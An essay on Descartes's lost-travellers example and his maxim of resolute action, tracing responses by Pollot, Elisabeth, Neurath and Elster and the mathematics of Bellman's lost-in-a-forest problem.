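# Descartes's lost travellers in the forest and the case for resolute choice

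## Descartes's second maxim and his defence of it, 1637 to 1649

The lost travellers in the forest are an example from the French philosopher and mathematician René Descartes (1596–1650). People lost in a forest, he wrote, should choose a direction, by chance if they have no better basis, and walk in as straight a line as they can, rather than wander about or stay where they are. Descartes used the example to support the rule that once a person has decided on an opinion, however doubtful, they should act on it as steadily as if it were certain. The rule applies to choices that reasoning cannot settle. It also bears on whether having adopted a plan gives someone a reason to carry it out, a question in modern decision theory, the study of rational choice.

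The travellers first appeared in Descartes's *Discourse on the Method for Rightly Conducting One's Reason* (1637), a short intellectual autobiography in which he told how he came to distrust most of what he had learned and how he meant to replace it. The first rule of his new method was to accept nothing as true unless he knew evidently that it was true. In philosophy he already treated whatever was merely probable as virtually false.

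Anyone who lives by that standard still has to make decisions, even though very little about how to live is evident. Descartes compared himself to a man rebuilding his house, who needs somewhere comfortable to live while the work goes on. For this purpose he drew up a provisional morality of "three or four maxims". It would keep him from being irresolute in his actions while reason obliged him to be irresolute in his judgements, and let him live as happily as he could in the meantime. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes* suggests that he may also have wanted to head off an old complaint against sceptics, that people who really doubted everything could not act at all.

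His first maxim was to obey the laws and customs of his country, keep the religion of his childhood, and otherwise follow the most moderate opinions of the sensible people around him. The example of the lost travellers belongs to the second. The third was to try to conquer himself rather than fortune, and so stop wanting what lay outside his power. It is uncertain whether to count a fourth, which was to spend his life cultivating his reason and looking for the truth.

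### The forest

Descartes's second maxim was to be as firm and resolute in action as he could, and to follow even the most doubtful opinions, once he had decided on them, as steadily as if they were certain.

Lost travellers can go wrong in two ways. They can wander this way and that, in which case each change of direction may cancel some of the ground they have gained. Or they can stay in one place, which Descartes thought worse. He did not explain the ranking, but the likely reason is simple enough: a wanderer may stumble out of the forest, and someone standing still will not. (Nobody in the example is coming to look for them.)

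So the travellers must pick a direction and walk. Descartes allowed that "perhaps only chance" made them pick it. He distinguished the reason for taking a course from the reason for keeping to it. The travellers may have no reason to prefer north to east, but once they have set off north they have a reason to continue, since a steady line in any direction eventually reaches an edge of the forest, and repeatedly changing direction may not. Whether a straight line is the best way out is a separate question, which mathematicians have studied since 1956.

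Descartes promises that the travellers will arrive somewhere, even if it is not the place they wanted, and that they will probably be better off there than in the middle of a forest. He compares walking in a straight line with remaining lost, and never claims that the chosen direction is the right one.

Descartes did not always prefer straight lines, either. Earlier in the same book, warning against political reformers, he preferred the old roads that wind around mountains to a direct route over rocks and precipices. He wrote that in his own theoretical inquiries he would go like a man walking alone in the dark, slowly enough to avoid falling. The travellers' situation differs from both of these because they have no road to follow and their time is limited.

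Descartes says the travellers should not change course for "feeble reasons", which implies that they may change course for strong ones. If they see a village, for example, they can walk to it. But Descartes did not say how weak a reason must be to count as feeble, and this matters once he introduces his more general rules.

### When one opinion is more probable, and when none is

Descartes drew two rules from the example of the lost travellers. Because we often have to act without delay, we should follow the most probable opinion when we cannot tell which is truest. When no opinion seems more probable than another, we should still choose one and afterwards treat it, in practice, as "very true and very certain".

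Travellers who half remember that the village lay to the west should walk west. That is ordinary good sense, and they have no need to choose at random. But travellers with no such memory face what philosophers now call indeterminacy, where the available reasons do not single out one best option. More thinking about what they already know will not help them, so they have to choose a direction without a reason for that one in particular.

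Once the travellers are walking, the advice to follow the most probable opinion can conflict with the rule against turning for feeble reasons. Suppose they chose north by chance, and an hour later they hear a faint noise that might come from a road to the east. If they had heard it at the start, it would have been reason enough to go east. Now it looks like the kind of reason Descartes told them to ignore. He seems to require a stronger reason for changing course than for choosing one.

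Descartes has a fair defence. Turning sets the travellers back, and faint noises come from all sides, so a walker who follows each of them is wandering again. But on this defence the travellers go on because doing so still gives them the better chance of getting out, and their earlier decision matters only because it put them where they are. The claim that they should go on *because they decided to* is stronger, and the forest passage doesn't require it, since Descartes's wording fits both claims.

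### Does the rule require self-deception?

Descartes justified treating a doubtful opinion as certain on the ground that the reason that led us to settle on it is itself true and certain. At first sight this seems a poor argument. The travellers are certain that they ought to choose a line and keep to it, but that does not make them certain that north is the way out.

The argument works better if the certainty concerns what one ought to do. As Brassfield explains in *Descartes and the Danger of Irresolution*, I may be very doubtful that an action is right, yet quite certain that it is the best idea I can come up with in the time I have and that I therefore ought to do it. A tie needs a small adjustment, because the chosen course is then only as good as the others. It is enough that none of them is better and that I have to take one.

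Most of the evidence suggests that Descartes did not mean his instruction to consider the opinion "no longer as doubtful" as advice about belief. If he had, he would have been asking for self-deception and breaking the first rule of his method one chapter after stating it. He limited the instruction to practical affairs in the same sentence. Following this limit, Kambouchner and Rouquayrol say in *Descartes' Ethics* that the opinion counts as true and certain only in relation to the situation as we have come to understand it. In October 1645, Descartes told Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia that he could not approve of trying to deceive oneself with false imaginings, even for the sake of contentment.

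Descartes therefore wanted people to act as if the opinion were true, without continuing to debate it. A traveller who walks north while going over the reasons for heading east is doing what he hoped to prevent. He reported that the maxim freed him from the remorse of weak minds, who take up a course as good and later judge it bad. He was asking people to control which questions they keep open while acting, which they can do without believing anything false. It may be hard, however, to set a question aside in practice while keeping it open in theory. In 1913 the philosopher and social scientist Otto Neurath argued that thinking itself needs rules of this kind, which challenges the division between practice and theory.

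### The distrust of promises

A passage shortly before the second maxim seems to conflict with it. Descartes counted all promises by which a person gives up some freedom among the excesses he meant to avoid under his first maxim. He reasoned that nothing in the world stays in the same state, and he expected his own judgement to improve. If he approved of something now and thereby bound himself to call it good later, it might by then have stopped being good, or he might have stopped thinking it so. He considered binding himself in that way a grave offence against good sense.

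A page after objecting to a promise that would have bound his future judgement, whatever he learned in the meantime, Descartes resolved to follow doubtful opinions as though they were certain. This second maxim bound only his conduct, and only against weak reasons for changing course. It is therefore consistent with his objection, provided that some reasons for turning count as strong enough. Travellers who dismissed every reason to turn as weak would have made the kind of promise that Descartes refused to make.

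Descartes made an exception for laws that let people make binding vows or contracts, whether for the security of commerce or to remedy "the inconstancy of weak minds". The second maxim is meant to cure the same inconstancy, so he knew of two treatments for it. One is now called precommitment, in which a person arranges in advance, through some outside device or penalty, that they will not or cannot change course later. The other is the person's own resolve. Descartes chose resolve for himself, and it is all the lost travellers have, since they have no contract and nobody to hold them to their line.

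### Pollot's objection and the reply of 1638

Descartes's *Correspondence* contains an exchange about the obvious danger in his second maxim. In February 1638, within a year of the maxim's publication, an acquaintance named Pollot sent him a list of difficulties through a go-between, Reneri (both names are uncertain in the standard French edition). The first was that if the opinion we have settled on is false or bad, we sink deeper into error or vice the more faithfully we follow it.

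Descartes answered in April or May. He conceded that he would deserve blame if he had told people without qualification to hold on to opinions they had once decided to follow, since that would be recommending stubbornness. His advice was instead to act decisively even while undecided in judgement. Once we have an opinion and judge no other to be better or more certain, we should act on it as constantly as if we knew it to be the best. He argued that this would not lead us deeper into error, because error can exist only in the intellect, which stays free and continues to regard what is doubtful as doubtful.

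Descartes added that he applied the rule mainly to actions that could not be delayed. He used it only provisionally, meaning to change his opinions as soon as he could find better ones and to look for them at every opportunity. He said he wanted to ease his conscience and to forestall critics who might say that universal doubt would lead to indecision and moral chaos. He now described decisiveness as a virtue between two vices, indecision and obstinacy.

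The part about the intellect does not answer the objection, because Pollot had mentioned vice as well as error, and vice, like harm, comes about through what people do. A traveller who walks towards a cliff with an open mind still reaches it, unless his open mind at some point leads him to change direction. Descartes's intention to keep looking and to change is his protection against the objection. Before Pollot objected, he had already written in the *Discourse* that he could not have followed other people's opinions without scruple unless he had hoped to lose no chance of finding better ones.

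Descartes's defence makes the maxim harder to apply. He said that the travellers in the forest should not turn for feeble reasons, but he wrote to Pollot that he would change his opinions as soon as he found better ones. These statements can conflict, because a slightly better opinion might rest on a rather feeble reason. Presumably he meant opinions that were clearly better, and found by proper inquiry rather than by second thoughts on the march, but he never said how strong a reason must be to justify a change. Anyone who applies the maxim has to decide this for themselves, which leaves room for obstinacy.

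### Resolution becomes a virtue: the letters to Elisabeth

In the summer of 1645 Descartes was writing about Seneca's *On the Happy Life* to Elisabeth, who was ill and troubled by her family's misfortunes. On 4 August he set out three conditions on which anyone can be content without outside help, and related them to the three rules of the *Discourse*. The first is to use one's mind as well as one can to find out what to do. The second is to keep "a firm and constant resolution" to do whatever reason advises, and not let passions or appetites turn one aside. The third is to bear in mind that, if one has lived by reason as far as possible, the goods one still lacks were never in one's power.

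The first condition has changed most since 1637. As Kambouchner and Rouquayrol point out, each person's own effort to judge has replaced the opinions and customs of his neighbours. The change in the second condition is less obvious but matters more for the travellers. In 1637 resolution meant keeping to a particular doubtful course despite feeble reasons to leave it, whereas by 1645 it meant doing whatever reason advises despite passion. A traveller who turns round because he finds good evidence that the village lies behind him has abandoned his course, but he has not broken the resolution of 1645.

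Descartes also raised the status of the rule. He told Elisabeth that virtue consists precisely in sticking firmly to this resolution, and that he knew of nobody who had explained the word in that way. Peixoto, in *Context and self-related reflection*, notes that this remark has no counterpart in the *Discourse*. Descartes had already used the phrase "a firm and constant resolution" in 1637, but about his method of inquiry, when he said that its four rules would be enough for him provided he made such a resolution never once to break them.

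Descartes still linked resolution to peace of mind. He argued that people who always do what their reason tells them have no grounds for repentance, even if events later prove them wrong, because the mistake was not their fault. But he conceded that virtue can be false when the intellect does not enlighten it. Our resolution to do well can then lead us into evil courses that we think good, and the contentment we get from such virtue is not solid.

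Elisabeth was not persuaded that resolution could do so much. She replied on 16 August that some illnesses take away the power to reason, or weaken it enough to leave even moderate people at the mercy of their passions. Repentance then seemed unavoidable to her, since we know that each particular failure need not have happened. On 13 September she added that events come too fast for people who govern to work out what would be best, so even virtuous officials do things they later regret. She did not think a clear conscience would satisfy them, because when things have gone wrong, people keep finding something more that they ought to have considered.

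That is a good objection, and it concerns the psychology of the maxim. Descartes had argued that a person who followed their best judgement is not to blame. Elisabeth doubted that such a person could ever be sure of having done so, because after a bad result they could go on questioning their own conduct indefinitely. Descartes's letter of 15 September says flatly that nothing causes regret and repentance except irresolution, but he was not replying to her, since her letter reached him only when he was finishing his own. The claim is too strong as a general one, because Elisabeth's officials acted promptly, on the best judgement they had time for, and still had regrets.

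### Irresolution, remorse and generosity in 1649

In his last book, *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), Descartes defined irresolution as a kind of apprehension, or anxiety, which holds the soul balanced among several possible actions so that it carries out none of them. In this article, which Brassfield quotes in full, Descartes is more forgiving of irresolution than the forest passage would lead one to expect. He wrote that it is useful because it gives us time to choose before we commit ourselves, and that it becomes bad when it lasts longer than it needs to and uses up the time for acting. He also distinguished two causes. Some people hesitate merely because the options look equally good, and feel no anxiety. Others fear choosing badly so much that even with a single thing to take or leave, they hold back and search uselessly for alternatives.

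Descartes traced excessive irresolution to too great a desire to do well and an understanding that has only confused notions. His remedy was to get into the habit of forming definite judgements about whatever comes before us, and of believing that we always do our duty when we do what we judge best, "even though perhaps we judge very poorly".

In this scheme, remorse comes from acting before irresolution has gone. Brassfield explains that a person can overcome hesitation long enough to act by attending to the attractions of one option, but the doubt returns, and remorse with it, as soon as their attention moves to the other. For example, a traveller might rush north in a moment of confidence without having settled the matter. He may walk as straight as a resolute traveller for a while, but he has no judgement to fall back on when he begins to think about the east.

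On Brassfield's account, Descartes could treat mere indecision as a serious moral failing because firm judgements about good and evil are the weapons with which the will resists the passions. People who have formed no such judgements follow whatever they feel at the moment. Brassfield applies the same point to people who are too lazy to deliberate. They suffer no anxiety, but they too have made no judgement that could guide them.

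Kambouchner and Rouquayrol remark that this remedy may trouble us, because it advises us to believe that we have done our duty even though we may have judged very badly. On Brassfield's reading, the belief is at least not false, because our duty is only to judge as well as we can. That holds for people who have made a real effort to judge. Someone in the habit of deciding quickly could skip that effort, and then their good conscience would be undeserved. Descartes's definition of the highest good guards against this, since it includes using all the power of one's intellect to judge well, but the article on irresolution does not when read alone.

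Resolution is also part of what Descartes, in *The Passions of the Soul*, called generosity, by which he meant justified self-esteem rather than open-handedness. Generous people value themselves for the one thing that truly depends on them, the use of their free will, and they feel a firm and constant resolution to use it well. He called this the key to all the other virtues. Elsewhere in the book he uses similar reasoning to argue that we cannot desire virtue too ardently. Virtue consists in doing the good things that depend on us, and a desire for what depends on us alone cannot fail to turn out well. Travellers who care most about choosing and walking well can therefore achieve that even if they are still in the forest.

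### Was the provisional morality temporary?

Scholars disagree about how much of his 1637 provisional morality Descartes meant to keep, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Cimakasky and Polansky hold that it was his final moral view. Marshall and Shapiro think that his later ethics grew out of it but went beyond it in new ways.

Descartes's remarks do not settle the matter. In 1647 he described the code as an imperfect ethics that one may follow provisionally until one knows better, and he looked forward to a "highest and most perfect" ethics that would presuppose complete knowledge of the other sciences. According to the record of a 1648 conversation with a young visitor, Frans Burman, he said he had included the rules only because schoolmen would otherwise accuse him of having no religion. Kambouchner and Rouquayrol doubt that story because piety plays so small a part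 in the rules. They think that the three main rules, with some adjustment, had stopped being provisional by 1645, and that by "imperfect" Descartes meant incomplete, because the code of 1637 did not cover the supreme good, the passions or free will.

There is a strong case that the second maxim was permanent. When Descartes told Pollot that he used it provisionally, he went on to speak of replacing his *opinions*, which is compatible with keeping the rule by which he acted on them. Unlike a man's lodgings while his house is rebuilt, the maxim met a need that Descartes did not expect to pass. He wrote to Elisabeth in September 1645 that only God knows everything perfectly, and that since we cannot have certain demonstrations of everything, we must sometimes take the opinion that seems most probable, so as not to be irresolute when the time comes to act.

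## Neurath and Elster on deciding when reasons run out, 1913 to 2009

On 27 January 1913 the economist Otto Neurath gave a lecture called "The Lost Wanderers of Descartes and the Auxiliary Motive" to the Philosophical Society of the University of Vienna. The society drew scientists and economists as well as philosophers, and it met again on 8 February to debate the lecture, as Poettinger reports in *The Uses of Rationality* (2017). Neurath later became a leading figure in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to rid philosophy of metaphysics.

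Neurath accepted the advice about the forest but thought Descartes had applied it too narrowly. Descartes expected theoretical inquiry to move from one certain statement to the next, which Neurath thought was impossible. As Howard explains in *Lost Wanderers in the Forest of Knowledge*, Neurath held that science depends on ungrounded decisions just as practical life does.

Neurath's argument starts from the way statements about the world depend on one another. Someone who reports that a liquid boils at 80 degrees takes for granted how thermometers work, what the air pressure was and what counts as boiling, and each of these assumptions rests on others. Neurath concluded that nobody can make a statement about the world without tacitly using countless others, along with concepts they already have. People can change those concepts, but they cannot discard them all and start again. So anyone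 who wants to build a scientific system "must operate with doubtful premises".

Poettinger draws two further points from the lecture. The first is that we can replace one or a few of the statements in our picture of the world by reasoning, but a lifetime is too short to replace them all. The second is that two rival systems may both be logically flawless, in which case we cannot use logic to choose between them. Descartes could have accepted the first point, since later generations can carry on the work. The second is more damaging to him because the problem would remain however long anyone went on thinking.

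Descartes had compared himself to a man who lodges elsewhere while rebuilding his house. Neurath's best-known image, which he first worked out in another essay of 1913, is of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, with nowhere else to stay. Whenever they remove a beam they must replace it at once, while the rest of the ship keeps them afloat. If knowledge grows this way, rules for acting under doubt can never be merely provisional, and they apply to the theorist as much as to the traveller.

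### Auxiliary motives and pseudorationalism

Neurath used the term "auxiliary motive" for whatever settles a choice that insight cannot. Stöltzner (2001), in *Otto Neurath 1913–1915*, describes auxiliary motives as procedures that add no new content to the matter in question. A traveller who tosses a coin stops deliberating but learns nothing about where the village is. Coins and dice are the purest examples, but people can also use voting, instinct or analogy in this way.

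Neurath thought that dice were the oldest device for deciding when reasons run out, and he added custom, religion, oracles and horoscopes. People who consulted an oracle usually believed that it told them something about their options. They were wrong, but on Neurath's account the oracle still helped them by getting them to act. People who no longer believe in omens have lost that help. They can draw lots instead, knowing that the lot carries no information, or they can persuade themselves that they have reasoned their way to an answer.

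Neurath called this last course pseudorationalism and thought it no better than superstition. In the translation printed in *Philosophical papers, 1913-1946* (1983), he complains that pseudorationalists do true rationalism a disservice by claiming insight where logic rules it out. He says the chief triumph of rationalism is "the clear recognition of the limits of actual insights". The traveller who tosses a coin is therefore more rational than one who convinces himself that forests always thin out towards the south.

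Both travellers may walk equally fast, but unlike the traveller with the coin, the second relies on a theory, which is likely to harm him later. If he sees through it after an hour, he loses his only reason for going south and may start to wander. If he remains convinced of it, he may explain away real evidence that the village lies elsewhere.

Neurath's charge of pseudorationalism is easy to overuse, however. Someone who heads west because of a vague memory of a village is relying on weak evidence, which is what Descartes told people to do when they had nothing better. The charge applies only if they exaggerate the evidence or invent it, though an observer may not be able to tell the difference.

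Neurath also used the idea in economics. He wanted planners to judge an economy by several measures of people's welfare, with no common unit such as money, so calculation alone could not identify the best plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, planners would have to rely on judgement, external goals or a coin flip.

In Neurath's later work, as Howard shows, the most important auxiliary motives were social and political values. Neurath believed that scientists, especially social scientists, choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well by asking which will better serve their aims. He wanted them to admit this and argue about those aims in public, since people with reactionary aims could otherwise hide them by pretending to follow reason alone.

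This stretches the original idea a good deal. Like a coin toss, a political aim is no evidence of which theory is true. But it does give people who hold it a reason to prefer one theory, and people who do not share the aim will reject that reason. Descartes's travellers have no further aims that could settle their choice. They all want to get out of the forest, and as far as they know every direction serves that purpose equally well.

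Hans Reichenbach, another philosopher of science, borrowed the forest for the opposite purpose in 1938. He compared the philosopher's task to putting up a signpost for "the wanderer in the forest of knowledge". It would show which further decisions follow from each decision the wanderer might make, which could save him from inconsistent choices, but it would leave the choice of direction to him. Reichenbach thought that this would reduce the arbitrary part of science to a minimum. Howard argues that Reichenbach's unnamed target was Neurath, and that Reichenbach's programme was itself a kind of pseudorationalism. That charge seems harsh, because Reichenbach admitted that some choices remain.

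Neurath took much more from Descartes's advice about choosing than from his advice to persist. Stöltzner mentions the wave and particle theories of light among the cases where Neurath recommended an auxiliary motive. A physicist might well have tossed a coin to decide which theory to work on and then given it a few years, since changing theories every week would allow little progress. It would have been foolish to go on treating the theory as certain once experiments gave evidence against it. The toss gave the physicist a way to start, but any reason to continue came from the effort of starting again.

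### Ulysses and the traveller

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster took up Descartes in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979, revised 1984). In Homer's story, the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it and survive, so he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them not to release him however much he begs. Elster made this the standard example of precommitment. He called this capacity imperfect rationality, because Ulysses is not rational enough to do without the ropes but is rational enough to think of using them.

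Elster's chapter on imperfect rationality places Descartes between Pascal and the problem of inconsistent time preferences. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, credits Elster with finding new ways to compare Descartes and Pascal. Mongin also reports Elster's view that belief is one of the states of mind that cannot be willed. This is a further reason to read the second maxim as a rule about conduct, since Descartes's travellers could not decide to believe that north is the way out.

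A later summary of a lecture course by Elster, *L'irrationalité*, explains inconsistent time preferences with the example of someone walking towards two buildings. From far off the taller building looks taller, but as the walker nears the smaller one in front, it begins to hide the other. The brain corrects this illusion for buildings but often fails to correct it for rewards. A person may prefer a large reward in the distant future to a smaller, earlier one, then switch when the smaller one is close, although nothing but time has passed. People who expect this of themselves have a motive to bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did.

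Ulysses knows from the start that he ought to sail past, and he expects to want something worse when he hears the song. Unlike Ulysses, the traveller sets out without knowing which direction is best. If he later wants to turn east, it may be because he is tired and frightened, but east may also really be better.

They also rely on different means. The ropes would hold Ulysses even if he had an excellent reason to get free, such as a fire on the ship. A traveller who has merely resolved to walk north can leave his line when he sees a village. But only his own judgement keeps him from following every faint noise, and he has to exercise it when he is most tempted. He could bind himself more as Ulysses did by giving his compass to a stubborn companion and promising to follow, but then he would depend on the companion to recognise a good reason for turning.

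*Ulysses' will* (2012) counts external constraints like the ropes as genuine self-control but not as willpower. On that usage, Ulysses controls himself before he reaches the Sirens and needs no willpower when he gets there, whereas the traveller needs it for as long as he is in the forest. Edward McClennen took up the question of whether the traveller's resolution can also be rational when the traveller would choose differently if deciding afresh, and proposed resolute choice as an alternative to precommitment.

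### Why a lottery is allowed but seldom required

In two lectures at Oxford in May 1987, later included in his book *Solomonic Judgements* (1989), Elster turned from people who cannot trust themselves to people who have no right answer to find. *Taming Chance* (1987) draws this contrast with his earlier work. Ulysses sets his reason aside because he expects it to fail him, whereas someone who draws lots does so because more reasoning cannot settle the choice.

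Reasons can run out in several ways. Two options may be equally good because they are identical, like two cans of the same soup, or because their differences exactly cancel out. They may be equally good as far as anyone knows, when finding out more would not be worthwhile. Or they may be incommensurable, meaning the chooser cannot rank them at all. Sometimes this is because values conflict, and the chooser cannot say how much of one good thing would make up for the loss of another. In other cases the chooser knows what the outcomes are worth but not how probable they are.

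The travellers seem to be in this last position. Elster rejects the inference that, since they know nothing, each direction is equally likely to be the shortest way out, because the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If all the options are equally likely, north has one chance in two when the traveller asks only whether the nearest edge lies to the north or not, but one in four when he lists north, south, east and west. Elster suspects that people prefer equal probabilities because they want a definite solution to every problem.

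The distinction affects when the traveller should act on what Descartes called feeble reasons. If north and east were exactly equal, a faint noise from the east would be enough to decide between them. If the traveller cannot compare them, he may still be unable to after hearing the noise. He would then be right to ignore it even if he had not yet taken a step. Some of Descartes's advice to disregard weak reasons can therefore be justified without appealing to the earlier decision.

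None of this obliges the traveller to use a lottery. Elster distinguishes decisions in which the surroundings can be taken as given from those in which other agents are trying to anticipate the chooser, where randomness can be necessary. A poker player who always bluffs in the same situations soon loses money. Elster also cites the Naskapi of the Labrador peninsula, who chose the direction of a hunt by reading the cracks in a heated caribou bone. One conjecture is that this kept the animals from learning the hunters' habits. If so, the hunters gained by choosing a new direction each time, and someone who kept to one line, as Descartes advised, would have gone hungry. No one is trying to anticipate the lost traveller, however. For decisions of this kind, Elster concludes that a lottery is sometimes rationally permitted but rarely if ever required, although a general habit of using one may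 be worthwhile because it saves time.

One objection is that the traveller could do without the coin. Philosophers say that someone picks when they take one of several options without a reason for choosing that one, as shoppers do with cans of soup. Elster admits that even a lottery depends on picking. Before tossing the coin, the traveller must decide whether heads means north or east, and he cannot keep tossing coins to decide that. If he can pick a meaning for heads, it seems he can also pick a direction.

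Elster's reply mainly concerns choices between people. Suppose that several patients have equal claims to one kidney. Giving it to the tallest would in one sense do no harm, since the claims are equal. But height may correlate with advantages that people already have, and other criteria would encourage people to spend effort on qualifying. A lottery avoids both problems, is simple and can be used anywhere. Only its simplicity helps someone alone in a forest, so the objection largely succeeds there.

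The objection to tossing a coin is weaker for people who find it hard to pick. The traveller may be able to decide what heads will mean, which commits him to nothing yet, even if choosing a direction outright would make him freeze. That would help the anxious kind of irresolute person Descartes described in 1649. A lottery is also useful when there are several travellers, as in the *Discourse*, and they disagree. Elster found a similar case in Thomas Gataker's treatise on lots, first published in 1619. Two people on a journey cannot agree which way to go, so they let the flight of the next bird that crosses their path decide, and neither can accuse the other of getting his own way.

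### The coin at every fork

In the 1987 lectures, Elster also uses the example of someone lost in a forest. To illustrate how an individual might decide by lot, he briefly imagines himself trying to get out of a forest and tossing a coin wherever the road divides. He would therefore use chance repeatedly, whereas Descartes's travellers use it once and then keep to the direction they chose.

The walker is not necessarily being irresolute, because he has to choose at a fork and his earlier toss did not settle which branch to take. Descartes's travellers have no road, and nothing in the forest forces a new decision on them, so if they tossed a coin every hundred yards they would be reopening a question they had already settled. Elster's walker would be doing the same if he took the left branch, began to have doubts, and went back to toss again.

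A traveller who tosses a coin at every fork could still go round in a circle. He would follow Descartes more closely by choosing a compass direction once, by chance if necessary, and then taking whichever branch lay nearer to it. His choices would then all favour the same direction, whereas separate tosses might cancel one another out.

Tossing a coin also takes some resolution to be of any use. Elster remarks that equal chances may seem acceptable while the coin is in the air, but that when it lands the loser may protest that nobody gave his case a fair hearing. A lone traveller can resist the result too. If he responds to heads by making it the best of three, the toss has settled nothing. Chance can take the place of a reason for choosing north, but the traveller must still be willing to treat the matter as closed.

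### The rituals of reason

People use lotteries much less often than they face choices that reasons can't settle. Elster's explanation is that we are reluctant to admit that reasons can run out, and prefer "the rituals of reason" to accepting its limits. Neurath had made a similar complaint about pseudorationalism, but Elster could draw on psychological studies. These had found that after a close decision, people tend to rearrange the arguments in their memory until the option they chose looks clearly superior. They may do some of this before deciding, by looking for a point of view from which one option wins easily and then adopting it.

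An experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, unpublished when Elster described it, suggests that the discomfort can affect what people do. Tversky offered his subjects two apartments that differed in price and distance from the campus. They could take one now, or keep looking and risk losing both. For some subjects, both apartments were good, but one was better on price and the other on distance. For others, both were rather poor, and one was better in both respects. More people kept looking in the first group, even though its apartments were better. A lost traveller might likewise keep searching the ground for clues because the directions look equally promising.

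Elster's most serious example is a dispute over the custody of a child. He believed that unless one parent was clearly unfit, courts usually could not tell which would be better for the child. He also thought that a long search for the answer made the parents more hostile, so what he called an "addiction to reason" could hurt the child the inquiry was meant to protect. He proposed tossing a coin. Critics found this callous and an evasion of responsibility. Their objection has some force if courts can learn something useful about the parents without doing too much harm, which is partly an empirical question. If they cannot, a judge who writes a long reasoned opinion acts no more responsibly than one who tosses a coin, though the losing parent may find the opinion easier to accept.

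Fear of regret also puts people off lotteries. Using one amounts to admitting that the decision was very close, so the chooser can expect to learn something later that would have changed it. Elster pointed out that a commander who tossed a coin to choose his plan, in order to confuse the enemy, might also face harsh criticism from others if the plan failed, even if randomising had been the best policy. Elster agreed with Descartes that people should judge a decision by what they knew when they made it, but like Princess Elisabeth he thought that they find this hard.

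In his 2007–08 course, Elster called the habit of applying reason outside its proper domain *surrationalité*. He regarded it as an overcorrection by people who know they are often irrational and respond by demanding reasons even where none are available.

In practice, it is hard to know when that point has come. A traveller who stops looking for clues must judge that another ten minutes would not be worth it, and he may have as little basis for that judgement as for choosing north. He cannot settle it by more research, because he would then have to decide when to stop that research too. Descartes's travellers avoid some of this difficulty because they have to act without delay. People with more time have to set themselves a limit, which will often be somewhat arbitrary.

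## Is walking straight the best way out? Mathematics and experiments since 1956

Descartes's advice assumes that travellers who pick a direction, by lot if necessary, and keep to it should get out of the forest after a shorter walk than if they kept changing direction. School algebra is enough to check this for a round forest.

### The price of wandering

A traveller who starts at the centre of a round forest with a radius of 100 steps gets out after 100 steps if he walks straight. If he turns to face a random direction after every step, he needs about 10,000 steps on average.

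If he is *d* steps from the centre, a step directly outwards changes *d*² to (*d* + 1)², which is *d*² + 2*d* + 1. A step directly inwards changes it to *d*² − 2*d* + 1. These average *d*² + 1. Every other direction also has an equally likely opposite, and the gains and losses again cancel except for the 1. Each random step therefore adds 1, on average, to the square of his distance. He leaves the forest when that square reaches 100², or 10,000, which takes about 10,000 steps. If the forest's radius were doubled, a straight walk out would take twice as many steps and a random one about four times as many.

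Few people would wander as badly as that. A traveller who turned at random only after every ten steps would need roughly 1,000 steps, because the average number of steps is about the square of the radius divided by the length of each straight stretch. So most of the benefit comes from making large turns rarely, and a bend of a few degrees lengthens his walk very little.

### Turning after three kilometres

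A traveller has walked 3 km in a straight line from the centre of a round forest with a radius of 5 km. He has 2 km left if he goes straight on, 4 km if he turns at a right angle (since 3² + 4² = 5²), and 8 km if he turns back. These figures assume that he started at the centre, has kept his line, and has learned nothing about the edge on the way. On those assumptions he should go straight on, and he would reach the same conclusion if he had forgotten deciding to walk this way and knew only where he was.

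Evidence of a nearer way out can change the answer. If he sees a road 1 km to his right, he should go to it. Suppose instead that he hears a noise that might come from such a road. If the road is there, turning saves him 1 km. If it isn't, he will have walked 1 km and still be about 1.84 km from the nearest edge, making his walk 0.84 km longer. To minimise his average distance, he should turn only if he thinks the road is at least 46 per cent likely to be there. For a possible road 1 km directly behind him, the threshold is 67 per cent.

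At the centre the figure would have been zero, because the edge was equally far away in every direction and he would have lost nothing by going towards the noise. Descartes never said how to measure whether a reason is too feeble to act on. By this measure, it is too feeble if its expected benefit is smaller than the expected loss from turning, which depends on where the traveller is.

### Bellman's lost hiker

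In 1956 the American mathematician Richard Bellman published a harder version of the problem. He asked what path a hiker should follow if he knows the exact shape and size of the forest but not where he is in it or which way he is facing. According to Finch and Wetzel's survey *Lost in a Forest* (2004), Bellman suggested two meanings of "best" path, the one with the shortest worst case and the one that gets the hiker out soonest on average. Most later work concerns the worst case.

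In a convex forest, meaning one with no inward bends or holes, a path guarantees escape if it cannot fit inside the forest, however one shifts or rotates it. The shortest such path is the best one for the worst case.

In a round forest that path is a straight line as long as the diameter, as Oliver Gross showed in a 1955 report for the RAND Corporation. *Bellman's Forest Problem and Computability* (Canel, 2026) gives a short proof. Any path shorter than the diameter can be placed with its midpoint at the centre of the forest. Every point on it is then within half its length of the centre, so the path never reaches the edge. In the 5 km forest, therefore, no path shorter than 10 km guarantees escape, and a straight line never takes more than 10 km.

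A straight line is also best on average if the hiker is equally likely to start anywhere in a round forest. This is not obvious, because most of a disc's area lies towards its edge, so a short local search might seem better. Treeby and Wang (2026) proved this long-standing conjecture in *Straight-line optimality in Bellman's lost-in-a-forest problem for Euclidean balls* by considering the starting points from which the hiker would still be in the forest after walking a given distance. As he walks without reaching the edge, he can rule out some starting points. He rules out the most by walking straight, since that takes him as far as possible from where he has already been. The average walk is then 8/(3π) times the radius, or about 4.2 km in the 5 km forest.

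The proof works for every distance, so the straight line also gives him the best chance of getting out before dark. He also has no reason to turn partway. If turning after 3 km shortened his average remaining walk, a path with that turn would be shorter on average than the straight line, and no path is. The case for persisting in a round forest therefore doesn't depend on assuming that he began at the centre.

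### Where a straight line can fail for ever

Bellman asked in particular about two idealised, endless forests. In either one, a hiker who walks in a straight line may never get out.

One such forest is a strip between two parallel edges. The hiker knows its width, but if he sets off parallel to the edges and keeps straight, he will walk for ever. He can be sure of getting out with one planned turn, by walking along two sides of an equilateral triangle whose height equals the strip's width, which takes at most about 2.31 widths. In 1961 Viktor Zalgaller found the shortest path that guarantees escape. It is a rounded version of this route, made of four straight segments and two circular arcs, and is about 2.278 widths long. Several other mathematicians later rediscovered it.

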